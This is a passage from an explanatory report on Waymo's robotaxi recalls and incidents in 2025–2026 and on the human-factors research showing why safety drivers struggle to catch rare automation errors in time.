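| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads |
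| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against a police officer's hand signal |

The number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious each fault was. Cars in the fleet share software, so a recall tends to cover all of them, and the number mostly rises as the fleet grows.

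The barrier fault seems to have stayed fixed. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with barriers between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and said that several of the objects were clearly visible and that a competent driver would have avoided them. This standard is stricter than the average driver used for comparison in crash statistics. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) limits the recall to software released before 7 November 2024, and NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, according to Fox News. Waymo has had more trouble fixing some later faults.

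### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the investigators thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

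Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and the company described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars detected the buses and stopped or began to stop, but then drove on because the software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another vehicle with priority. The feature for keeping out of the way was an old one, but it caused this planning error only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September.

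Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix across the fleet so that its cars would prioritize staying stopped for a bus over clearing the bus's path. When it filed the recall on 10 December, it knew of 12 police citations for the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more incidents. Its *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five may not have had it yet.

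The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road on school mornings and afternoons. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo apparently did not, since the district was still repeating the demand in January. Waymo did bring two cars to a four-hour trial with seven of the district's buses. A district official, quoted in an article in the files of the Oregon Legislature, said two or three more violations followed.

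By mid-January the total in Austin had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, or 23, according to Education Week (2026). Education Week also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Austin's four or five new violations in eight weeks, a period that included the winter holiday, are a lower rate than 1.5 a week. The correction probably helped in Austin, but violations continued.

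In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. However, the period after the correction lasted nearly a year, during which the fleet grew, while the period before it lasted about two months from the wide release of the faulty software. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if each car had become much less likely to pass a stopped bus. The later incidents do show that the correction was incomplete or that the recalled fault was not the only way for a Waymo car to pass a stopped bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026, although citations undercount violations and schools close for the summer.

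It's hard to say how human drivers compare. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November update had made the cars better than people at handling school buses, but the article gives no figures. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates. People do commit the offence too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that passed a bus on 12 January 2026 after a remote assistant gave it wrong advice. Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. One bus stop can't show whether people or Waymo's cars pass buses more often per encounter.

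### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*), and crews recovered it four days later, according to WDBO.

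As with the school buses, the car perceived the hazard but planned the wrong response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo defined the fault as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, yet the report lists only the San Antonio event. Waymo drove most of its early miles in Arizona and California, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed until the company expanded into places with heavier storms. A safety driver would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the San Antonio event, because the water was in plain view and the car was already slowing.

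Waymo had no software fix ready on the day of the accident, so as an interim measure it narrowed the cars' operational design domain to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In the recall report of 6 May, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy.

The restriction, which relied on weather forecasts and maps, proved insufficient after about a month. In May two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, including Dallas, Houston and Austin, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The recall describes cars that fail to stop for floodwater, whereas these two stopped in it, so the software may have made a different error.

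These accounts cover only three cars, and people also drive into floodwater. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars came to a flooded road and correctly turned back.

### Freeway road works

Waymo's cars had trouble with road closures before they carried passengers on freeways. One evening in April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled into a coned-off area by a Highway 101 on-ramp, and five other Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it in. The first car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, where Waymo then required a human driver. Staff needed up to 30 minutes to clear the cars, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

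The problem became more dangerous when the cars began using freeways without a safety driver. In April 2026, on two dates eight days apart, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Stopping or swerving in fast traffic is risky, which is a good reason to keep moving, but entering the construction zone was the greater danger here.

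In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that on one such ride the car sped up with construction signs and police lights ahead. Police pursued it until it left the highway.

Waymo stopped freeway service and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

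The incursions also resumed. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to AutoSpies' account of Waymo's later recall filing, there were eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its ban on 11 November, calling the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman pointed to similar events in May, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

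Waymo says that none of the recent incidents involved a collision or an injury. This is limited reassurance because the sample is small and people work on foot in these zones. Even if one incursion in ten led to a collision, there would be about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of seeing no collisions in eleven incursions.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on a software correction. It has suspended driverless operation on US freeways until the correction is ready. The company told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

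### Police officers, emergency scenes and failed signals

The recall for hand signals, filed on the same day, followed a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car had stopped on a signal from one of the police officers directing traffic at an intersection, but it moved off after cross traffic blocked its view of the officer and the intersection looked clear. It then collided with a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same collision. It places the crash in Austin, gives the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph and records property damage but no injuries.

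The software apparently treated the officer's instruction to wait as over once a passing truck blocked the officer from view, whereas a human driver would normally keep waiting. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, too recently to know whether it works.

On the day Waymo completed that update, one of its cars tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. This was the second incident the DMV cited for its ban. The agency has told Waymo that, before its cars return to freeways, it must show they can detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones.

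Driverless cars can also cause harm by stopping in the wrong place. Video from the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near the scene, according to the Dallas Observer. How often this happens is largely unknown. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report by San Francisco's county transportation authority, notes that the federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to report obstructed emergency crews, unplanned stops or traffic violations. Since January 2025, California has asked robotaxi companies for data on stopped vehicles that block the road, but the first reports made public were heavily redacted.

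There is even less evidence on failed traffic lights. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, but didn't say how many or for how long. A May 2026 video from Dallas appears to show a Waymo car driving through a red light, which the company said "was heavily dimmed". Neither account shows what the software detected, so both incidents are reasons to investigate further but not yet evidence of a particular defect.

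### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo agreed that its cars had behaved wrongly in the school-bus and construction cases, but it has not agreed that its car did so in a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The driverless car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, towards an elementary school less than two blocks away. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had minor injuries.

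Waymo defended the car's reaction in a statement that Fox News printed in full, saying that the software detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the difference mattered to the child, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

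In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators ask whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before the collision, given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. They also plan to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not show whether the car was cautious enough, because it puts the driver in "this same situation", presumably at the same approach speed. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have been going slower.

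Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much slower would have been enough. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers:

starting speed² − final speed² = 2 × deceleration × distance

Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 289 − 36 = 253. A car that began braking equally hard at the same point could therefore have stopped before reaching the child from √253, or about 15.9 mph. Going roughly 1 mph slower might have avoided the collision. The estimate relies on speeds that Waymo reported and ignores timing, since a slower car would have been somewhere else when the child ran out. Still, it shows how a car can react faster than any person and hit someone it would have missed if it had approached slightly more cautiously.

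The crash statistics cannot show whether the car approached too fast at 17 mph. They count one pedestrian injury either way, and Waymo's low total of such injuries doesn't show how safe its cars are near this school at drop-off time. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, is also examining the crash and has yet to determine a probable cause. Measuring how fast human drivers pass the school at drop-off time would help both agencies judge the car's speed.

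## Theory: why supervising an automated car is difficult

An attentive safety driver could probably have corrected several of the errors that led to Waymo's recalls, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into floodwater. But psychologists and engineers have doubted for decades that people stay attentive enough to catch such errors when a machine does nearly all the work.

### The ironies of automation

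*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use, and the operator needs more of it than usual because something has gone wrong. The operator also has to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. Watching is no easier, because the operator has to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly,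 even though the company installed it to do the job better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The argument about fading skill is weaker for cars, since safety drivers and owners can still drive manually on other trips. They can also see the road, while a plant operator depends on instruments. But they usually have only seconds to act, rather than the minutes that some plant failures allow. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

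### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring came from research that began in the Second World War. British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious motive to do well. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem to find the best shift length, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps.

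In a two-hour session of watching for rare events, people's accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book about tank crews and similar teams. This decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found that performance usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the loss comes in the first 15.

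People also miss more signals, and respond more slowly, when signals are rare. Laboratory signals are far more common than the dangerous errors of a good automated car. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, shows three classic results from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. By the end of those tasks, people were detecting between half and three quarters of the signals. At 30 mph, a car that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles makes one about every 333 hours, so its errors are about 10,000 times rarer than the signals in those tasks.

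The laboratory percentages are poor estimates of a safety driver's catch rate, because a child in the road is easier to notice than a double step on a dial, and the car's milder mistakes may help keep the driver alert. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to driving than its size. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), which tested the idea in a simulator, points out that supervising a car has the main features of a vigilance task, since the driver must watch for long periods for rare and unpredictable events.

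### Why detection declines

One explanation is that the supervisor has too little to do. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task. A supervisor on a quiet road would then have less attention available when something suddenly goes wrong, even early in a shift.

Other psychologists think watching is hard work and depletes attention. People doing vigilance tasks rate their mental workload near the top of a standard scale, and their stress hormones rise. In one experiment, self-reported fatigue increased by 120% over 40 minutes. These findings suggest that monitoring isn't restful, but they don't rule out Young and Stanton's theory, because a dull task can also be tiring.

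How best to help supervisors depends on which explanation is right. If underload is the cause, they may do better with extra work, such as calling out hazards, but if depletion is the cause, that work could make them worse, and they need rest. Experiments with more complex watching tasks have not settled the question. When people monitored three displays, their performance fell from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout.

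People may also become less willing to respond. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background, from the observer's criterion, the amount of evidence needed before responding. *The vigilance decrement* reports that the criterion often becomes stricter during a watch. This may be because people start out expecting too many signals, then expect fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. A safety driver could make the same adjustment after weeks of worrying about hazards that the car then handled correctly.

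Observers may also look away or daydream for a while. The review concludes that no single explanation fits all the evidence and that several causes can operate at once. This limits what any one safeguard can do. A camera can detect a safety driver looking at a phone, but it cannot easily detect one who is watching the road and waiting too long to brake.

### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked reliably for a long time. A break can reverse the vigilance decrement, but a driver returning from one still has months of experience with a car that nearly always gets things right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In a car, the competing task might be reading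 a phone message or writing notes about the test drive.

Experience encourages drivers to look away because an error rarely happens while they do. At 30 mph a car covers about 67 metres in five seconds. If it makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, the chance that an error falls within a five-second glance at a phone is about 1 in 240,000. Someone who takes 100 such glances a day could expect to go more than six years before an error occurred during one.

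Over an eight-hour shift, those glances still add up to about 1.7% of the driving time, so even a supervisor who caught every error the rest of the time would miss about 1.7% of the errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the car makes errors.

### How many errors the supervisor must catch

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as one system, whose failures depend on the software's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to correct them. If the car makes *e* dangerous errors per mile and the supervisor's catch rate is *c*, then:

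crashes per mile from uncaught errors = e(1 − c)

This assumes that every uncaught error causes a crash, which is pessimistic, since other road users sometimes get out of the way. Suppose human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles. To match them, a car that errs every 10,000 miles needs a supervisor who catches 98% of its errors, and a car that errs every 100,000 miles needs one who catches 80%. The first car's supervisor can miss only 2% of errors, and the 100 glances at a phone would account for almost all of that.

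Better software makes the supervisor's task easier only if the catch rate does not fall. It may fall because, as errors become rarer, supervisors wait longer between them, get less practice and trust the car more. A full-time safety driver averaging 30 mph would need more than a year and a half to cover 100,000 miles. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervisors can therefore find it harder to ensure safety as the software matures. The third column below uses invented catch rates to show how this could happen.

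| One dangerous error every | Catch rate needed to match human drivers | Assumed catch rate | Resulting crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 98% | 99% | One per 1,000,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 80% | 75% | One per 400,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 0% | 50% | One per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the first and second rows, the software becomes ten times better, but the share of errors that the supervisor misses rises from 1% to 25%, and the car crashes more often than human drivers do. In the last row, the software crashes less often than human drivers even without a supervisor. If the share of missed errors rose only from 2% to 20% during the same tenfold improvement, the crash rate would not change. The danger therefore depends on how steeply this share rises in practice as the software improves, which only measurements from fleets can show.

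Supervisors can also cause crashes, for example by braking hard for a hazard that the car was already handling and being hit from behind. If *m* is the number of needless interventions per mile and *k* is the share of them that cause a crash, the formula becomes:

crashes per mile = e(1 − c) + mk

Suppose a supervisor intervenes needlessly once every 1,000 miles and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes a crash. That adds one crash per million miles, half the allowance in the example. The supervisor must then catch 99% of errors instead of 98% in the car that errs every 10,000 miles, and 90% instead of 80% in the car that errs every 100,000 miles.

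Supervision reduces crashes only if it prevents more crashes per mile (*ec*) than it causes (*mk*). If the software errs once every million miles, a supervisor who catches half of the errors prevents one crash every two million miles but causes two over the same distance. A safety driver who intervenes at the slightest doubt will probably catch more real errors but also intervene needlessly more often, so a company cannot assume that telling its drivers to take over more readily will make the car safer.

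### Errors that leave too little time

Even a fully attentive supervisor needs time to react and the car needs distance to stop. Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and that its error becomes visible 1.5 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is 20.1 metres away. Assume that the supervisor takes one second to react and that the car then brakes at 7 m/s². It covers 13.4 metres during the reaction, which leaves 6.7 metres, or half a second of travel at full speed. The speed at impact is:

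√(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 6.7) ≈ 9.3 metres per second, or about 21 mph

The late braking removes just over half of the car's kinetic energy, which could make the injuries less severe, but the error is still uncaught under the formula. The supervisor would need about two seconds of warning, or a reaction time of about half a second, to stop in time. Steering around the obstacle might also work if the next lane were empty.

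Supervisors have even less time if they expect the car to act. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) note in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* that people commonly overestimate what current automated cars can do. A manual driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian step out, but a supervisor may first wait to see whether the car will brake. If the car normally slows at a comfortable 3 m/s², it starts braking from 30 mph about 2.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. The supervisor needs two of those seconds to react and stop the car, which leaves roughly 0.3 seconds to notice that the braking has not begun. If the car normally brakes later and harder, waiting may use up all the time available.

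Some dangerous errors leave the supervisor too little time to react, which limits the catch rate. If one in ten does, no supervisor can catch more than 90% of dangerous errors. The supervisor of a car that makes one every 10,000 miles therefore cannot reach the required 98%. If the car makes one every 100,000 miles, the supervisor could still reach the required 80%, but only by catching eight out of nine of the errors that leave enough time.

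A supervisor would have had plenty of time to act during Waymo's school-bus violation in Atlanta, but much less before its collision with the child in Santa Monica. Koopman and Osyk say that a company testing cars on public roads must show both that its supervisors are alert and capable and that a person can correct the software's typical failures in time. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

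### What could raise the catch rate

People already accept imperfect supervision of learner drivers. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a blog post defending the use of safety drivers, concedes that test cars put the public at risk but compares them with teenage learners, who first drive with an adult beside them. The comparison is fair about the public's tolerance of risk, and a safety driver has the advantage of sitting at the controls. But it is weaker for mature software, which makes mistakes less often than learners, whose frequent mistakes keep the adult watching.

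*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating the variability of human behaviour mainly as a source of error, since many safety measures work because people can adapt. This adaptability is a good reason to have a person available when a car meets a situation its designers did not foresee, but it does not show that the person will notice the situation in time. Supporters of supervision have more specific answers to that problem.

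Short shifts have the best support in the vigilance research. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could restore performance, as could telling people how well they were doing, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. Researchers who studied soldiers on simulated sentry duty recommended shifts of an hour or less. Since much of the decline comes in the first half hour, safety drivers may need to swap even sooner to stay near their best.

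Training may also help. In several experiments, people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when the signals became rare. In another, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline during the watch. A company could have safety drivers practise on a closed track or in a simulator where the car fails often. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to the working system, because operators would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so supervisors need general strategies as well as rehearsed reactions.

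Gaze monitoring addresses lapses of attention directly. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that measures attention using data from the driver and the vehicle, and can trigger warnings. A prompt alert could stop a five-second glance from becoming a ten-second one. However, Cabrall and colleagues warn that alerts which seem unnecessary can make drivers distrust the system. They propose that the person drive instead, with the automation taking control only when the driver is distracted. This would avoid much of the monitoring problem, but a company could not use it to test whether its software can drive alone.

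Safety drivers can also gain time by anticipating where the software tends to fail. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites interviews with 26 safety drivers who had learned to brake, steer or take over early to cope with defective software. In the time-budget example, a driver who expected the error and had a foot over the brake might react in half a second and stop just short of the obstacle. But early takeovers lead to more needless interventions, and they can hide faults from the developer because it never sees what the car would have done.

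This knowledge can also go out of date. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a software release in August 2025, so a safety driver who had watched the earlier version stop correctly at buses would have had no reason to expect it.

Owners supervising driver assistance get few of these aids. They may know where the car tends to fail on a familiar commute, but they usually have no colleague to take over after half an hour, and they must rely on the carmaker's built-in monitoring.

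## Experiments: how people respond when the automation fails without warning

The theory of supervision predicts that people will miss some of an automated car's errors, but not how many. Researchers can count these misses by putting volunteers in a simulator or on a test track, letting the automation drive for a while and then making it fail. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how reliable the car has been or whether the driver must hold the wheel. Most of the volunteers in the experiments below were students, company employees or other private drivers, so the findings apply more directly to owners using driver assistance than to trained safety drivers.

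### Slower detection and slower reactions

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute ride in a simulated automated car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, they report that the detection rate fell steeply and reactions slowed during the drive. The vigilance decrement found in early laboratory work with dials therefore also occurs with road scenes. Participants also rated the task as demanding and stressful, and struggled to stay engaged.

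Supervisors also take longer than manual drivers to respond to a hazard. In a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson, described in Green's essay *Death By Uber 3*, another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the car's lane. People driving manually responded after about 0.9 seconds, and people supervising automation after about 2.4. At 40 mph, a car travels nearly 90 feet in the extra 1.5 seconds. Some of the supervisors may have seen the vehicle promptly and waited for their own car to brake.

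Steering errors can be harder to spot, because a car may drift for a while before it is obviously in danger. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made automated steering fail and found that response times depended on the severity of the failure and the driver's mental load. Their statistical model, which includes variation within and between drivers, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The variation matters because crashes come from the slowest responses. For example, if drivers have two seconds to respond and take 1.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second, about one in six responds too late.

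### What drivers learn from the car's earlier mistakes

A car that has recently made mistakes may keep its supervisor more alert than one that has made none. Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020), in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, tested this with 48 people in a simulated suburb. The car's automatic emergency braking missed some hazards, worked perfectly or raised false alarms, and the driver then had to catch a potentially fatal failure. The paper calls the car Level 3, but its drivers had to watch for failures, as Level 2 drivers do.

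Drivers were more vigilant and handled the dangerous failure better when the braking system was prone to misses. Green reports that when the system missed a crossing pedestrian after braking for all the earlier ones, most cars hit that pedestrian. Drivers also performed significantly worse with more automation, whichever way the system erred.

The over-cautious system did not keep drivers as alert, even though its mistakes were also visible. A likely reason is that drivers who see the car brake for nothing learn only that it stops too readily, not that it could fail to brake for a pedestrian. A test car that often brakes needlessly may therefore do little to keep its safety driver from becoming complacent.

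Training supervisors on a simulated car that misses hazards may help, but the benefit may not last. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people took three drives in a simulated Level 3 car, which failed early or late in the third. Their trust dropped immediately after the failure and later recovered fully. They monitored the car more when the failure began and less again when it ended. Level 3 drivers, unlike safety drivers, are allowed to do other things while the car drives, so a safety driver might stay wary for longer. Still, a company that trains people with simulated failures probably has to repeat the training.

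### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Some supervisors look straight at a hazard and still do not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo Cars employees. In two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, the car did not brake for an obstacle in its lane, so only the driver could prevent a collision.

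Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed those 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). The test car, a Volvo with a safety driver in the back seat, followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) for 30 minutes on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. The obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, came into view about 11 seconds ahead, then disappeared behind the lead car. When the lead car swerved out of the lane, the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away, and the test car gave no warning.

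Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle with their eyes on it. With so few drivers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 19% to 39%. Only 30 of the 76 had to hold the wheel, and some of the drivers who crashed never touched it. People sometimes misquote the 28% as the share who crashed with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues put the share who crashed at one third, perhaps because they rounded up or included drivers who were looking elsewhere.

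The drivers had little time, but enough to avoid the obstacle. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h, which leaves 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to react. Even counting from 2.5 seconds before impact, when the whole obstacle was visible, a driver had about 1.1 seconds to start braking. The drivers could also steer around it, as the lead car had just done, and there was no other traffic.

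The drivers also knew that the car had limits. Sixteen received written instructions, and the other 60 attended classroom training that covered situations such as objects in the lane. All drivers got a reminder if they looked away too long or too often, and those who had to hold the wheel also got one if they let go. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

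Drivers crashed at similar rates and responded at similar times whether or not they had to hold the wheel. But the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points in crash rates. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel might also help more in other situations, such as when the car drifts out of its lane.

The catch rate from the earlier formula was at most 72% here. If human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, as in the earlier example, a car with this catch rate would need to go about 140,000 miles between dangerous errors to match their crash rate. This assumes every error is as hard to catch as this one.

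### Why looking is not the same as being ready

95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been instructed otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 77% either did not realise that they needed to act or realised too late. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle.

These answers need some caution because drivers gave them after the event, and anyone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say the car should have avoided it. Among drivers who did not crash, 74% had also expected the car to act or had been unsure, but most of them realised, sometimes late, that they had to do something. Expecting the car to brake is dangerous mainly when the driver keeps expecting it for too long.

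Video of the drivers supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues timed when drivers first showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, and began steering and braking. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step or skipped some steps. The inflatable car surprised drivers earlier than the garbage bag did, but they put their hands on the wheel and began steering at about the same time for both.

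Drivers may also be less ready to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a manual driver's gaze guides the hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people using automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, but strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision after taking over.

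Gaze still helps identify which drivers are at risk. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the half hour before the obstacle appeared, which linked crashing to looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common of these habits, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. A camera that checks only whether the driver is facing forwards would detect that habit but would treat the staring drivers as attentive.

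### When the car gives a warning

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compared the silent failure with a second test-track experiment, in which the car drove without supervision and issued a takeover request, a signal to resume control, shortly before an obstacle came into view. Every driver took over and none hit the obstacle. They handled it about as well as drivers who had been driving manually, which suggests that the obstacle was not unreasonably hard to avoid. The length of the automated drive made little difference, although even the longer one lasted less than 15 minutes.

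The drop in crashes from 28% to zero can't be credited to the alert alone, because drivers in the second experiment also had a different job and were already in control when the obstacle appeared. More importantly, a car can issue a takeover request only if its software detects that it needs help, and in a silent failure it does not. Good results with takeover requests are therefore weak evidence of whether a safety driver would respond in time to a pedestrian that the software has missed.

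The drivers on the track also had less time, about three seconds to deal with the silent failure. Under draft United Nations rules that Pipkorn described in 2020, a Level 3 car that asks its driver to take over would have to wait at least 10 seconds for a response before starting a manoeuvre to reduce risk.

Taking control also does not mean the driver is paying full attention again. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) includes experiments on public roads in which all participants responded to takeover requests. But for up to 15 seconds after a request, they looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving. At 60 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds. A study that measures only how quickly people switch off the automation would miss this drop in attention.

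Some of the lost attention goes to the car's own screens. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator. During manual driving, they mostly watched the road, but during automated driving they looked at a tablet for long periods, even though they had no unrelated task to do. The tablet showed upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so looking at it was partly supervision. Designers of such displays have to consider what supervisors will miss on the road while reading them.

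### Displays and shared steering

Two experiments published in 2026 tested ways to help drivers when the automation fails without warning, one using displays and the other shared steering. Neither established that its aid reduces collisions.

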